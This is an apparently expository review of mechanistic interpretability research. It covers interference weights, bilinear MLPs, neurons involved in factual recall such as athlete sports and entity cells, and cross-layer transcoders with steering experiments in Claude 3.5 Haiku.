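In the two-layer model, the researchers also tried to express a second-layer feature in terms of first-layer features. The connections were dense and involved a great many first-layer features, rather than the few strong connections they had hoped for. Either the model actually combines that many features, or most of the connections do nothing useful.

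### Why large weights can be meaningless

Interference weights are connections that don't help the model and exist only because its features share too few dimensions. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) trained a small network in which 128 input features connect to 128 output features through a 16-dimensional vector. There are 128 × 128 = 16,384 connection weights, but the vectors that write to and read from the 16 dimensions contain only 2 × 128 × 16 = 4,096 numbers, so training can't set each connection separately. Making the useful connections large also creates weights between other pairs of features that the task doesn't require.

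In this toy network, the unwanted weights overlapped in size with the others, so no cutoff could separate them. Olah and colleagues' preliminary view is that interference may be the main obstacle to describing a model as a whole, rather than just its behaviour on one text.

### Weighting connections by co-activation

To filter out connections between features that are never active together, Ameisen and colleagues multiply each connection weight by a measure of how active the two features are at the same time. With w for the connection weight, zᵢ for the earlier feature's activation and zⱼ for the later one's, their preferred version is

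adjusted weight = w · average(zᵢ · zⱼ) / average(zⱼ)

where the averages cover a large sample of text. The fraction is the earlier feature's average activation, counting most heavily the tokens on which the later feature is strong. Suppose "Michael" has a connection weight of 0.6 to the Michael Jordan feature and an average of 2.0 by this measure. Its adjusted weight is 1.2. An unrelated feature with a connection weight of 3.0 that is never active at the same time gets zero. For the feature that says the name of a game, this removed many unrelated connections and kept sensible ones, such as a feature for ultimate frisbee.

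The adjustment can make a weak connection look strong. A feature with a connection weight of 0.02 but an average of 50 gets an adjusted weight of 1.0, nearly as much as "Michael". Ameisen and colleagues found many cases where a tiny weight became one of the strongest connections, so the adjustment reorders the list as well as cleaning it. Like the attributions, it also misses complete suppression. A feature that always switches a later one off is never active together with it, so their connection gets an adjusted weight of zero.

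For predicting triggers, I think a more basic drawback is that the result no longer comes from weights alone. A combination of features that never occurs in the sample counts as interference, even if it would activate the later feature when it did occur. The Hindi letter was a discovery of this kind. Interference weights are real connections in the model, and Olah and colleagues mention the hypothesis that they help to cause adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model fail. They lean towards thinking that alignment research can mostly ignore these weights, but aren't fully convinced.

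Researchers can also look only at features from one narrow subject. Ameisen and colleagues did this for two-digit addition, and most of the raw connection weights made sense. Features for particular numbers fed features for pairs of digits, such as a 6 and a 9, which fed features for sums. This works when the researcher already knows which subject to study.

### Interference in a trained language model

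Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) provide direct evidence from a trained transformer in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. Their model has one layer and 2.9 million parameters, few enough to measure what individual connections do. When the model reads "ACETYLCHOLIN", it correctly predicts a final "E" after the token "IN". But the largest direct connection from "IN" to any output token goes to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Whenever this connection has an effect, it makes the prediction worse.

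The researchers measured each connection's effectiveness, which is how much the model's output probabilities depend on it, and its helpfulness, which is how much the prediction error rises without it. A connection's size did not reliably predict either measure. The largest connections were the useful ones for a feature that predicts Chinese characters, but they suggested the wrong trigger for a feature that fires on line breaks in program code. The line-break feature's largest positive inputs came from the token's position in the text, and a second input through attention roughly cancelled them out. The connection from the line-break token itself was weak. Attention signalled that the text was code, and negative weights from other kinds of white space kept the feature off unless the token was a line break.

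Sorting connections by effectiveness helps a good deal. When Turner and colleagues removed the least effective 70%, the model's error rose by about 0.01, from 3.38. Removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1. But writing out every connection between tokens, features and outputs had expanded the model to 331 million weights, so the remaining 15% is still about 50 million, roughly 17 times the original model's parameter count. About half of the connections in a random sample were helpful on average, though often only very slightly. Turner and colleagues conclude that a better filter wouldn't fix this and that researchers need a better set of features. If they are right, interference is only part of the reason lists of connections are so long.

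### Training for fewer connections

Some researchers try to prevent the problem during training. *sparsely connected cross layer transcoders* describes transcoders in which each feature can depend on only a few earlier ones. The results were moderately encouraging. However, to save memory, the method uses an ordinary transcoder to select which features can be active, so the sparse connections don't explain the whole computation.

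A more radical approach is to train the language model itself with most of its weights set to zero. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (leogao, 2025) reports that this produces circuits that hold across texts and that researchers can trace down to individual neurons. Such models are less capable for their size. Turner and colleagues also cite a replication in which the small, readable circuits sometimes did not accurately reflect what the model computed.

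### Bilinear layers

Changing the activation function makes it possible to read an MLP's weights without any approximation. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, studied layers in which each neuron multiplies two weighted sums of its input:

neuron = (w · x) × (v · x)

There is no ReLU and no threshold. If w reads "Michael" and v reads "Jordan", the neuron computes *michael* × *jordan*, which is 1 for Michael Jordan and 0 for the other three names. It is an AND, and the layer's output along any direction is a sum of such products, each with a fixed weight:

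output = Σᵢⱼ qᵢⱼ · xᵢ · xⱼ

The weights qᵢⱼ form the interaction matrix, which distinguishes an AND from an OR. Attributions on a single text could not do this. The AND has a positive weight for the pair of names and zero weight for each name with itself. An OR, *michael*² + *jordan*² − *michael* × *jordan*, has a positive weight for each name with itself and a negative weight for the pair.

A real interaction matrix has far too many entries to read one by one, so Pearce and colleagues break it into eigenvectors, directions whose squared contributions add up to the output. For the AND, this gives

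*michael* × *jordan* = ¼(*michael* + *jordan*)² − ¼(*michael* − *jordan*)²

One name alone makes both squares equal to 1, and they cancel. With both names, the first square is 4 and the second is 0, so the result is 1.

Pearce and colleagues found the same pattern in a six-layer model trained on simple children's stories. One feature is active on words like "not" and "never" and makes positive words such as "good" more likely to come next. Its strongest interactions pair features for negation with features that predict negative words, and neither kind has much effect alone. Its interaction matrix has one large positive eigenvalue (0.62) and one large negative one (−0.66), as expected for an AND. Activations computed from only the two corresponding eigenvectors had a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's actual activations. Pearce and colleagues say they cherry-picked this example, but in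 larger models too, two eigenvectors were enough for a correlation above 0.75 for most features, measured only where the feature was active.

Bilinear layers don't solve two of the earlier problems. The input and output features came from sparse autoencoders, which depend on a sample of text. Those features also share a limited number of dimensions, so even an exact interaction matrix can contain interference.

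The larger obstacle is that the method doesn't apply to most current language models, which use gated layers. These also multiply two sums but first pass one of them through an activation function. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) points out that getting a bilinear layer requires training a model from scratch. Pearce and colleagues found that bilinear layers reach the same loss as gated ones for equal training time and a slightly worse loss for equal data. *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* (2025) reports that the gap is sometimes larger. It proposes an activation function that matches the performance of the usual ones and keeps the weights readable, but developers would still have to choose it before training.

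## Evidence from single neurons: how early layers turn names into facts

Most language models don't have bilinear layers, so researchers can't read the interactions between inputs directly from the weights. They can still study the original layer's own neurons instead of a transcoder's features. This avoids the question of whether a transcoder is faithful to the layer, but it is difficult because most neurons respond to many unrelated things. Much of this work concerns factual recall, where researchers know both the input (a name) and the correct output (a fact about whoever or whatever has that name).

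### Enriching the subject

Researchers first tried to find where a model stores a fact. In 2022, Dai and colleagues searched for "knowledge neurons", which matter for one fact across different phrasings. In the same year, Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing, in which a researcher garbles part of the prompt and then restores internal vectors to see which ones bring back the right answer. Their work drew attention to MLPs in the middle layers. But in 2023, Hase and colleagues found that editing weights elsewhere could also change a fact. Locating a fact this way therefore reveals little about how the model retrieves it.

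In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) traced how information moves from the prompt to the answer. They studied GPT-2 (the version with 1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion), using about 1,200 prompts for each that the model completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by", followed by "Apple". In their account, the early MLPs add many facts about the subject to the vector at its last token ("Music"). The relation ("is owned by") then reaches the last token of the prompt, where attention heads use it to extract the matching fact.

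To measure the enrichment, the researchers converted the subject's vector into a ranking of the vocabulary, as if the model had to predict a word from it immediately. They then calculated the share of the top 50 tokens that occur in Wikipedia passages about the subject. For "Iron Man", the top tokens include "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". The average share approaches 50% in the upper-middle layers, compared with 4% for the average of the subject's token embeddings in GPT-2. When the researchers zeroed the outputs of consecutive early MLPs at the subject token, the share fell by about 88%. Zeroing attention outputs instead reduced it by less than 30%.

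This is good evidence that early MLPs supply much of what a model recalls about a subject. But the test is coarse, since it removes ten MLPs at a time, and the conversion to words is only approximate in early layers. Some facts also seem to be stored in attention heads. In about 30% of the cases where GPT-2's attention extracted the answer, the weights of some attention head already linked one of the subject's tokens to that answer.

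### Probing for the neurons involved

Gurnee and colleagues used sparse probes to look for individual neurons that represent specific properties of the text. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts such a property from a model's activations, and a sparse probe uses at most *k* neurons. If a probe with *k* = 1 is accurate, a single neuron represents the property. If accuracy is poor with one neuron but high with several, the property is either in superposition or a combination of simpler ones. For instance, "living female soccer player" might need three neurons because it combines three properties.

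The neurons the probes found for compound words such as "social security" all had higher recall than precision on the labelled test data, meaning they produced more false alarms than misses. On a wider range of text, they also fire on many unrelated sequences, though a list of a neuron's strongest examples can hide this. For the neuron that fires on "factors" after "prime", 16 of the 20 strongest examples in ten billion tokens were a fragment of German words that start with "Schönhe".

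Some neurons seemed to respond specifically to players of one sport, but most of them responded to words about that sport in general. The exception was a "hockey" neuron that looked more like a neuron for Canada. A probe that tells athletes apart therefore doesn't show that a neuron detects names, or how it would do so.

### Five layers that look up a sport

The athlete study that produced the AND gate for Michael Jordan is the most thorough attempt to explain this step. In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) chose athletes because one part of a name rarely determines a person's sport, so the model has to combine the parts. They selected 1,500 baseball, basketball and American football players for whom Pythia 2.8B gave the correct sport a probability above 50%. Some of these may have been lucky guesses, because a random guess among three sports is right a third of the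 time.

The Google DeepMind team then simplified the model step by step, checking that it could still identify the sport. Much of the extraction happens in one attention head in layer 16. By combining that head's weights with the output vectors for the three sports, the researchers got three directions for reading the sport from the residual stream. Using these directions in place of everything from layer 16 onwards lowered accuracy only from 100% to 98%. Accuracy was still 85% when they also dropped the text before the name, replaced attention from layer 2 onwards with its average output, and stopped after layer 6.

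For names of two tokens, the researchers also reduced the first two layers to a sum of one vector for the first name and one for the surname. The next five MLPs, with about 50,000 neurons in total, mapped this sum to the athlete's sport with 86% accuracy. Adding the vectors doesn't compute an AND of the two names, so the five MLPs must do all the combining. These MLPs come from a real language model but are isolated enough to test in detail.

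### Single-step detokenization, or hash and lookup

The team tested two hypotheses about these layers. Under *single-step detokenization*, many neurons each read the two names directly, compute an AND, and write out everything the model knows about the athlete. To save space, each neuron serves several athletes. One that serves Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan computes roughly

(Michael or Tim) and (Jordan or Duncan)

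The neuron therefore also fires on "Tim Jordan", and it promotes facts about both players whenever it fires. But each athlete has a different set of neurons. All the neurons in Michael Jordan's set promote his facts, while the facts they promote about other players vary from neuron to neuron and mostly cancel out.

Under *hash and lookup*, the first few MLPs turn each name into a vector of its own, called a hash, which is nearly at right angles to the hashes of all other names, even those that share a word. Neurons in the later MLPs then match hashes to facts. This would make it possible for one neuron to recognise both players without firing on the mixed-up names, which no single neuron can do with the raw sum. Write h(name) for a hash of length 1, and give the neuron the input weights

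w = h(Michael Jordan) + h(Tim Duncan)

The dot product of w with either player's hash is about 1. Its dot product with h(Michael Duncan) is about 0, because that hash is nearly at right angles to both players' hashes. Hashing requires no knowledge of athletes, and an MLP with random weights should be fairly good at it. All the facts would be in the later layers.

The researchers deliberately stated both hypotheses in a strong form that could fail, and did not expect either to be exactly true.

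### Testing for a single step

If single-step detokenization is right, the five MLPs work in parallel, without depending on each other's outputs. The Google DeepMind team tested this by cutting the path between each pair of MLPs. For example, they gave MLP 4 the average output of MLP 2 over all athletes instead of its output for the current one, and left the input to the later attention heads unchanged. Performance dropped significantly, especially for paths that started at MLP 2. This is only weak evidence against the hypothesis. If MLP 2 always doubled the surname's vector, MLP 4 would come to depend on the doubling, and cutting the path would hurt performance even though MLP 2 had not combined anything.

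The hypothesis also implies that the same neurons matter for every fact about a person, because the AND on the name is always the same. The team found nine facts the model knew about Michael Jordan. They replaced the activity of each neuron in the five layers, one at a time, with its average over all athletes, and measured the effect on each answer. For nearly every pair of facts, the correlation between the effects was very low. The one moderate correlation was between the year of Jordan's NBA draft (1984) and the year of an Olympic Games (1992), possibly because both answers are years. The test covers only one athlete, and other neurons may compensate for the replaced one, but the results are still very different from what the strong form of the hypothesis predicts.

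The most elaborate test used the non-linear excess, this time with averages over many names:

excess = E(A and B) − E(not A and B) − E(A and not B) + E(neither)

A means that the first name is Michael, B means that the surname is Jordan, and E is the average activation over all names that fit the description. The researchers combined about 100 first names with about 100 surnames to get about 10,000 names. Only one fits "A and B", about 100 fit each of the middle terms, and the rest fit "neither".

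For each neuron, they calculated how much the excess rises across the activation function, which separates computing an AND from amplifying one. They kept only the increases, multiplied each by the neuron's direct effect on the attention head in layer 16, and added up the results. They then divided this sum by the total excess in what the head reads. Under single-step detokenization, the ratio should be close to 100%. The median over athletes was about 23%, so the neurons that compute the AND typically deliver less than a quarter of the excess directly to the head. Most of the remainder must pass through at least one more neuron first.

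The team advises against relying too heavily on this number because it is a difference of differences of differences and depends on several subjective choices, although the result seemed robust to those choices. A low ratio is evidence against a single-step computation, but the extra steps may add nothing new. For example, if one neuron computes the AND and writes "plays basketball", and a later neuron amplifies that signal, the amplification raises the total but not the part delivered directly, so the ratio falls.

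### Testing for hashes

The strong form of hash and lookup also failed. It predicts that a probe cannot read the sport from the residual stream until lookup begins. But when the researchers trained a probe on 80% of the names and tested it on the rest, its accuracy rose fairly smoothly from layer to layer. Accuracy started at about 50% on the sum of the two name vectors, compared with 33% for chance, because some names are distinctive. It rose more sharply between layers 4 and 5, which suggests that layer 5 is somewhat specialised in lookup. Pure hashing should also treat known and unknown names alike, but MLP outputs were larger for known names, even in MLP 1.

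The evidence in favour of hashing comes from swapping surnames. A weighted sum gives the same total for two names before and after they swap surnames. The team measured how far each MLP departs from this rule:

|MLP(A) + MLP(B) − MLP(C) − MLP(D)| / |MLP(A) + MLP(B) − MLP(C′) − MLP(D′)|

Here A and B are two known players, C and D are the names formed by swapping their surnames, and C′ and D′ are arbitrary unknown names. A ratio of 0 means the MLP preserves the sum. A ratio of 1 means its outputs for "Michael Duncan" and "Tim Jordan" are no closer to its outputs for the real players than its outputs for other unknown names are.

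Most of the MLPs scored between 0.6 and 0.7, compared with 0.2 to 0.4 for MLPs with random weights. In the residual stream, which also carries the original sum forward, the ratio rose from about 0.3 after layer 2 to 0.5 after layer 6. Training has therefore made these layers better at separating names that share a word. Hashing requires this, but this doesn't show that hashing is the layers' main purpose. The researchers favoured a weaker version, in which the early layers mostly hash but also carry some information about the sport. They admit that this version is extremely hard to falsify.

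### The baseball neuron

One neuron, number 6045 in layer 5, did have a recognisable role. It is more active on the names of baseball players than on those of other athletes, with an AUC of 89.3%, meaning that for a random pair of one baseball player and one other athlete, it is more active on the baseball player 89.3% of the time. Fixing the neuron at its average value raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284.

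The neuron is partly an amplifier, since its input and output directions have a cosine similarity of 0.456 and it therefore tends to strengthen a signal that is already there. Its input direction also overlaps somewhat (0.22) with the direction from which the head in layer 16 reads "baseball". But when the team removed the known baseball directions from its input, the AUC fell only from 88.7% to 83%, so the neuron must also use other information. This could be the hashes of individual players or a different "baseball" direction written by an earlier layer.

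The researchers tried to decide between these explanations by keeping only the part of each athlete's vector at right angles to the vectors of all the other athletes. The neuron still had an AUC of about 60% on this part. They later realised that this does not show that the neuron recognises individuals, as it had first seemed to. If each vector is a shared "baseball" direction plus noise, removing 1,500 noisy examples of that direction can still leave some of it behind.

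The neuron seems to respond to more than baseball. In news articles, it was active on text about baseball and sometimes on text about other sports, such as cricket. In Wikipedia articles, it also fired on the first word of "External links".

### Is there anything in between to find?

Nanda and colleagues consider their attempt to explain the five layers mostly a failure. Their best guess is that early MLPs convert a name into something like an entry in an enlarged embedding table, from which later layers can read the person's sport and other attributes. They suspect there is little more to interpret in how the layers do this. They recommend treating this part of the model as a black box and studying how later layers use the facts.

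They support this with an argument about memorisation. Knowing that LeBron James plays for the Los Angeles Lakers doesn't help anyone guess Donovan Mitchell's team. If some property shared by many players did predict the team, a model could generalise from it, and the task would not be pure memorisation. The only properties left are specific to one player, like "is LeBron James", or irrelevant, like "first name is George". A neuron between the name and the answer then amounts to a weighted list, for example

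3 · (is LeBron James) + 1 · (is Aaron Judge) + …

Google DeepMind's researchers argue that in a pure memorisation task, such a list has no shorter description. They contrast this with a neuron in an image model that detects vertical edges. We could also describe that neuron by a list of images, but "vertical edge" is a better description because edges help to classify new images.

The argument is sound for pure memorisation, but recalling an athlete's sport isn't entirely memorisation. The probe's 50% accuracy on the summed names shows that rules of thumb help, and a model could represent these rules in an understandable way. The argument also doesn't rule out an intermediate feature for the person, which would matter a great deal for tracing. "Michael" and "Jordan" could first produce an "is Michael Jordan" feature, which could then trigger "plays basketball". The second step would have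 no explanation more general than the fact itself, but a researcher could still trace both steps. Nanda and colleagues think it fairly likely that features for individual people exist, but they doubt that finding them would explain how the MLP's weights work.

The failure to find structure is only limited evidence that none exists. The team tested 1,500 facts on about 50,000 neurons, which leaves many possible explanations open. However, they also trained small networks to memorise random labels for pairs of integers, and these were no easier to interpret even though the team knew all the data.

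Commenting on the study, LawrenceC agreed that there may be no good mechanistic account of recall, and hoped that no interesting reasoning depends on it. For a dangerous capability, it might be enough to recognise the circuits that use facts, without knowing how the model looks the facts up. Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, suggested retraining the five layers to change one athlete's sport and seeing which weights change. Nanda objected that such training may leave the old fact in place and add a stronger one elsewhere, so the changed weights might not be where the original fact was stored. In a later review of the project, Nanda called the results fairly negative and recommended other approaches, such as transcoders.

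### Building a fact store by hand

To test whether a lookup could work without meaningful steps, researchers can build one. In *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues construct MLPs that store any given list of facts, instead of training them to do so. Here, a fact links an input vector, such as one for France, to an output vector, such as one for Paris.

In their MLP, an encoder with an activation function turns the input vector into a short code, and a linear decoder expands the code into the output vector. A simple way to get the codes is to compress the output vectors with a random matrix. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma implies that the compressed vectors remain distinguishable with high probability even if the code length grows only with the logarithm of the number of facts, so squaring the number of facts only doubles the code length.

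Storing F facts this way takes on the order of F log F parameters. No method can do fundamentally better, because specifying one of F possible answers takes about log F bits and the MLP must store F answers. An earlier construction needed more than 100 times as many parameters as a trained MLP, and failed on unevenly distributed vectors like those inside language models. The new construction's parameter count grows with the number of facts at the same rate as a trained MLP's.

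This makes the suspicion of Nanda and colleagues plausible. An efficient fact store can have a simple overall design even though no single number in its random code stands for anything a person could label. The design differs from hash and lookup, where the hash identifies only the name and contains no facts. The code in this MLP already identifies the answer, so the encoder has to store the facts.

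There is less evidence that language models work this way. Dugan and colleagues found that one measure of how tightly packed the output vectors are predicts the capacity of both trained and constructed MLPs very well, but two mechanisms with the same capacity can use different steps. The researchers also put fact-storing MLPs into one-layer transformers and changed what the model recalled by swapping in an MLP with other facts, without retraining. The transformers used such MLPs reliably only when the researchers removed the residual connections and froze parts of attention, so it is unclear how much of this applies to ordinary models.

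### Neurons for relations

Later studies found more local structure than the athlete study had. In *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked at the relation in a prompt, such as "the CEO of" in "the CEO of NVIDIA", instead of the subject. They tested 12 relations in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 2. For each relation, they ranked neurons by how well their activity separated prompts about that relation from prompts about the others. They then set the top 3,000 neurons to zero and tested the model on 50 facts whose subjects they had not used for the ranking. In the 7B model, 3,000 is less than 0.4% of what they count as MLP neurons.

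Accuracy fell clearly for most relations, while setting 3,000 random neurons to zero made little difference. Because the subjects were new, the neurons can't just store particular people or companies. Each relation had its own prompt templates, so the neurons might respond to the wording. But the neurons, found with English prompts, also mattered in most cases when the researchers translated the questions into five other languages.

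The number of neurons needed varies a lot by relation. For the constellation that a star belongs to, removing 50 neurons cut accuracy from 80% to 50%. For people's occupations, the model still got about 20% right after losing 50,000. Across the 12 relations, the 7B model could answer 103 questions with the top 1,000 neurons removed but not with the top 3,000 removed. Removing only the neurons ranked 1,001 to 3,000 made it fail on just 25 of these, so most of the failures required removing both groups.

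These neurons are only loosely "relation-specific." The sets for a person's mother and father share 2,053 out of 3,000 neurons, partly because the questions were about many of the same people. Removing the neurons for one relation sometimes worsened the model's performance on a seemingly unrelated relation and sometimes improved it. The 7B model got better at questions about people's mothers when the neurons for 5 of the 11 other relations were removed.

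These findings are consistent with the athlete study. Most of these neurons are in the middle layers and relate to the question asked about a subject, while the five layers in Pythia identify the subject largely regardless of the question. Liu and colleagues also selected thousands of neurons at a time, which doesn't show how any one neuron's activity arises from earlier signals.

### Neurons for people and places

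Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) report in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* that a single neuron in an early layer can give access to the facts a model has stored about a person or place. They call such neurons entity cells, after the "grandmother cell" of neuroscience, a hypothetical brain cell that responds to one particular person.

To find a candidate, they used prompts that mention the same entity in different ways, such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". They measured each neuron at the last token of the name, in standard deviations from its average on 399 general prompts. With z for this value, they scored each neuron by

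score = (average of z)² / (standard deviation of z)

A neuron gets a high score for an entity if it is strongly active in every prompt about that entity. The researchers scored neurons this way for 200 popular entities in Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba. For 99% of the entities, the highest-scoring neuron was in the first six of the model's 28 layers. The same neuron usually scored highest for different spellings of "Barack Obama", for "FBI" and its full form, and for "Paris" in several languages.

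They then tested the candidate neurons by multiplying their activity by a negative number. Multiplying by −3 lowered the model's score for recalling facts about Obama from 1.0 to 0.123, while its score for Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 neurons, 131 had a similarly specific effect.

For the reverse test, they replaced the name in a question with "X", as in "Who is the spouse of X?", and gave that token the vector of an average entity. They then set the value of the entity's own neuron. They tested the 109 questions that the model could answer with the name in place, and counted a success if the first token of the answer was among the model's top five predictions. The success rate was 63.3% with the right neuron, and 1.8% with either another entity's neuron or the average vector alone.

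The effect depends heavily on the model. The table shows how many of the 200 cells passed the first test, and how many of those entities also passed a version of the second one that could use up to five neurons:

| Model | Passed suppression | Also passed activation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

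In OLMo, suppressing a cell also affected the control entity, so the cells there are less specific than the numbers suggest.

The interventions are also stronger than plain ablation. A factor of −3 pushes the model away from the entity instead of just removing the neuron's contribution, so this intervention doesn't show that the model needs the neuron. For the activation test, the researchers tried strengths up to 200 times the normal deviation from the average entity and reported the best one for each entity, which they acknowledge may be optimistic.

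It is also uncertain how much these neurons combine words. Many of the 200 entities have one-word names, like Boston or Brazil. In the researchers' list, Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid share a neuron, as do Japan and the Empire of Japan. In these cases the neuron may mainly detect the last word. That can't be true of every entity, since Mexico and New Mexico have different neurons.

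### One neuron or many

An entity cell resembles an extreme version of single-step detokenization, in which one neuron recognises a person and gives access to all the facts about them at once. Pythia 2.8B probably has no such neuron, at least for Michael Jordan. In the test with nine facts about him, a neuron with a large effect on all nine would have raised the correlations and stood out in the scatter plots, which the researchers also checked.

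Both findings may be right. They come from different models, and the results for Llama and Mistral show that what holds for Qwen2.5 need not hold elsewhere. Entity cells were also more common for popular entities, while a list of 1,500 athletes includes many obscure ones. The methods also measure different things. If a model recognises Obama through many neurons, removing one may hardly matter, even though activating it strongly is enough to retrieve facts about him. Yona and colleagues describe the cells as access points, though not necessarily the only ones, to facts spread across many other neurons. The evidence does rule out the general claims that early layers always recognise a name with one neuron and that they never do.

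Yona and colleagues show what happens when they change an entity cell's activity, but they don't report which earlier signals produce that activity. The athlete study's methods could help fill this gap. For a name like Michael Jackson, measuring the non-linear excess before and after the activation function would show whether the cell computes the AND of "Michael" and "Jackson" itself or amplifies an AND that an earlier layer has already computed.

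## Evidence from interventions: concepts traced through larger models

Steering an entity cell shows how the cell affects the answer, but not what made it active. To test a traced input, a researcher has to change that input and see whether the later feature changes too. This requires features for every layer and a map of how they connect on a given text. Anthropic built both for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model it released in October 2024.

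### One set of features for all layers

Tracing a whole model with ordinary transcoders requires one for each layer, and the paths get long when similar features recur across layers. On the text "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a seven-step path containing only Copenhagen features, each amplifying the one before.

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) shortens such paths. Each of its features reads from the residual stream at one layer, but has a separate decoder vector for the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. Many layers' features therefore share the work of rebuilding one MLP's output:

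MLP output at layer ℓ ≈ Σₖ W_dec(k→ℓ) · zₖ, for all layers k up to ℓ

Here zₖ holds the activations of the features that read at layer k. Training is similar to that of an ordinary transcoder, except that it sums the squared errors across all layers. On the Copenhagen text, features that read at layer 1 replace the whole chain. The drawback is that a cross-layer feature can skip steps that the original model takes.

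The replacement model is the original model with every MLP's output replaced by the CLT's reconstruction. Attention works as usual, but each feature's input now depends on the outputs of features in earlier layers, so errors build up from layer to layer. With the largest CLT for the 18-layer model, which has 10 million features, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test texts. These texts were harder than average because the researchers kept only those where the original model was right but less than 80% confident. An independent CLT for GPT-2 small, described in Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, reached 59% token accuracy with about 590,000 features.

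The replacement model picks a different word from the original model half the time, so it is a poor basis for explaining a particular answer. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a *local* replacement model for each text they study. They measure the gap between the MLP's true output and the CLT's reconstruction at every layer and token, and add it back as a constant. They also freeze attention and normalisation at their values on that text. These changes guarantee that the local model's output equals the original's, so the match is not evidence that both models reach it by the same steps.

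The attribution graph maps this local model. Its nodes are the tokens of the text, the active features, the candidate next tokens and the added gaps, called error nodes. Each link is an input attribution, including any routes through attention, and a path that reaches an error node ends there. Even a short text can produce millions of links. Pruning the nodes with little influence on the output typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the explained behaviour by about 20%. The researchers then manually group features with similar roles.

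Grouping features can hide large differences between them. For "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the 18-layer model predicts "basketball" with 65% confidence, and the graph has two main paths. One runs from "plays" and "sport" to features that promote the names of sports in general. The other runs from the name to basketball features, which promote "basketball" and suppress "football". The group labelled with Jordan's name includes a feature in layer 1 that already responds to the pair "Michael Jordan", the kind of person feature that Google DeepMind's team thought likely to exist. But the group also includes features for "Michael", features for other celebrities, and features with several unrelated triggers. One of these responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Michael Jordan.

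### What steering can test

An attribution graph describes the substitute model, so the researchers test it by steering the original model. They choose a group of features and a range of layers, and multiply the group's activations by some factor, often −1. They calculate how this changes the MLP outputs in that range, hold those outputs fixed at the changed values, and let the original model run normally from there. Holding the outputs fixed avoids counting an effect twice, since a change in layer 2 could otherwise cause a change in layer 3 that the researchers were also adding by hand. Setting a feature to zero often has too little effect on the answer, probably because the features capture only part of the mechanism, so the researchers use negative factors.

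This procedure makes some results certain in advance. Suppose a "Dallas" feature has activation 3.0 and a connection weight of 0.4 with a "Texas" feature, so it contributes 1.2. Multiplying its activation by −1 changes the contribution to −1.2, which lowers the Texas feature's value before its threshold by 2.4. If the Texas feature reads from a layer within the chosen range, this drop is guaranteed whatever the original model's MLPs do, because the researchers have changed the residual stream it reads by a known amount.

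Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that steering is almost certain to confirm direct links, so it is mainly a test of indirect ones. If "Dallas" activates "Texas" and "Texas" activates "say Austin", then inhibiting "Dallas" should also weaken "say Austin" and change the answer. This prediction can fail because the result depends on how the original layers after the chosen range process the changed signal.

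### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a CLT with 30 million features. The model completed one prompt, "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", with "Austin". It might have memorised a similar sentence or first identified Texas as the state containing Dallas.

In the graph, the lexical features at the input respond to "Dallas", "state" and "capital". The "Dallas" features activate a group of features for Texas, which is abstract in the sense that the word "Texas" doesn't appear in the prompt. The "capital" features activate a "say a capital" group. Both paths lead to features that promote "Austin", and a shortcut also connects "Dallas" to "Austin" without passing through Texas. In graphs of this kind, features tied to input words are most common in early layers,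 abstract features in middle layers, and features that promote a particular next word in late layers.

When the researchers inhibited the Dallas features, the Texas and "say Austin" features weakened, "say a capital" hardly changed, and the model output the capitals of other states. When they inhibited the "capital" features, "say a capital" and "say Austin" weakened, and Texas hardly changed. Inhibiting "say a capital" made the model output answers that weren't capitals.

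In the most informative experiment, Lindsey and colleagues swapped the intermediate step. They ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and recorded which California features were active. When they then inhibited the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps needed stronger activation when the new place was not a US state.

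The swap is good evidence that the model uses a representation of the state to find the capital, because a memorised link from "Dallas" to "Austin" would not produce "Sacramento" when the prompt still contains "Dallas". However, the swap changes the state features directly, so it tests only what happens after them, not how the model got from Dallas to Texas.

### The opposite of "small" in three languages

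In the second case, the model is prompted for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The prompts share no wording ("small", "petit" and "小"), so any feature that has the same effect in all three must respond to meaning. The tokenizer splits the French "contraire" into pieces, which the model combines before it activates features for the idea of an opposite.

Lindsey and colleagues found three groups of features that they could change separately. Features in early layers, at the word itself, represent the size aspect of its meaning. Features in middle layers, at the last token, represent the request for an antonym. Other features, also at the last token but in the first few layers, track the language, for example by responding to an opening quotation mark in a French text.

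| Features swapped | Replacement | Resulting answer |
|---|---|---|
| Antonym (middle layers, last token) | Synonym features from an English prompt | A synonym of "small" in the language of the prompt |
| Size (early layers, at "small") | Temperature features from an English prompt about "hot" | An antonym of "hot" in the language of the prompt |
| Language (first few layers, last token) | Features for another language | The same answer in that other language |

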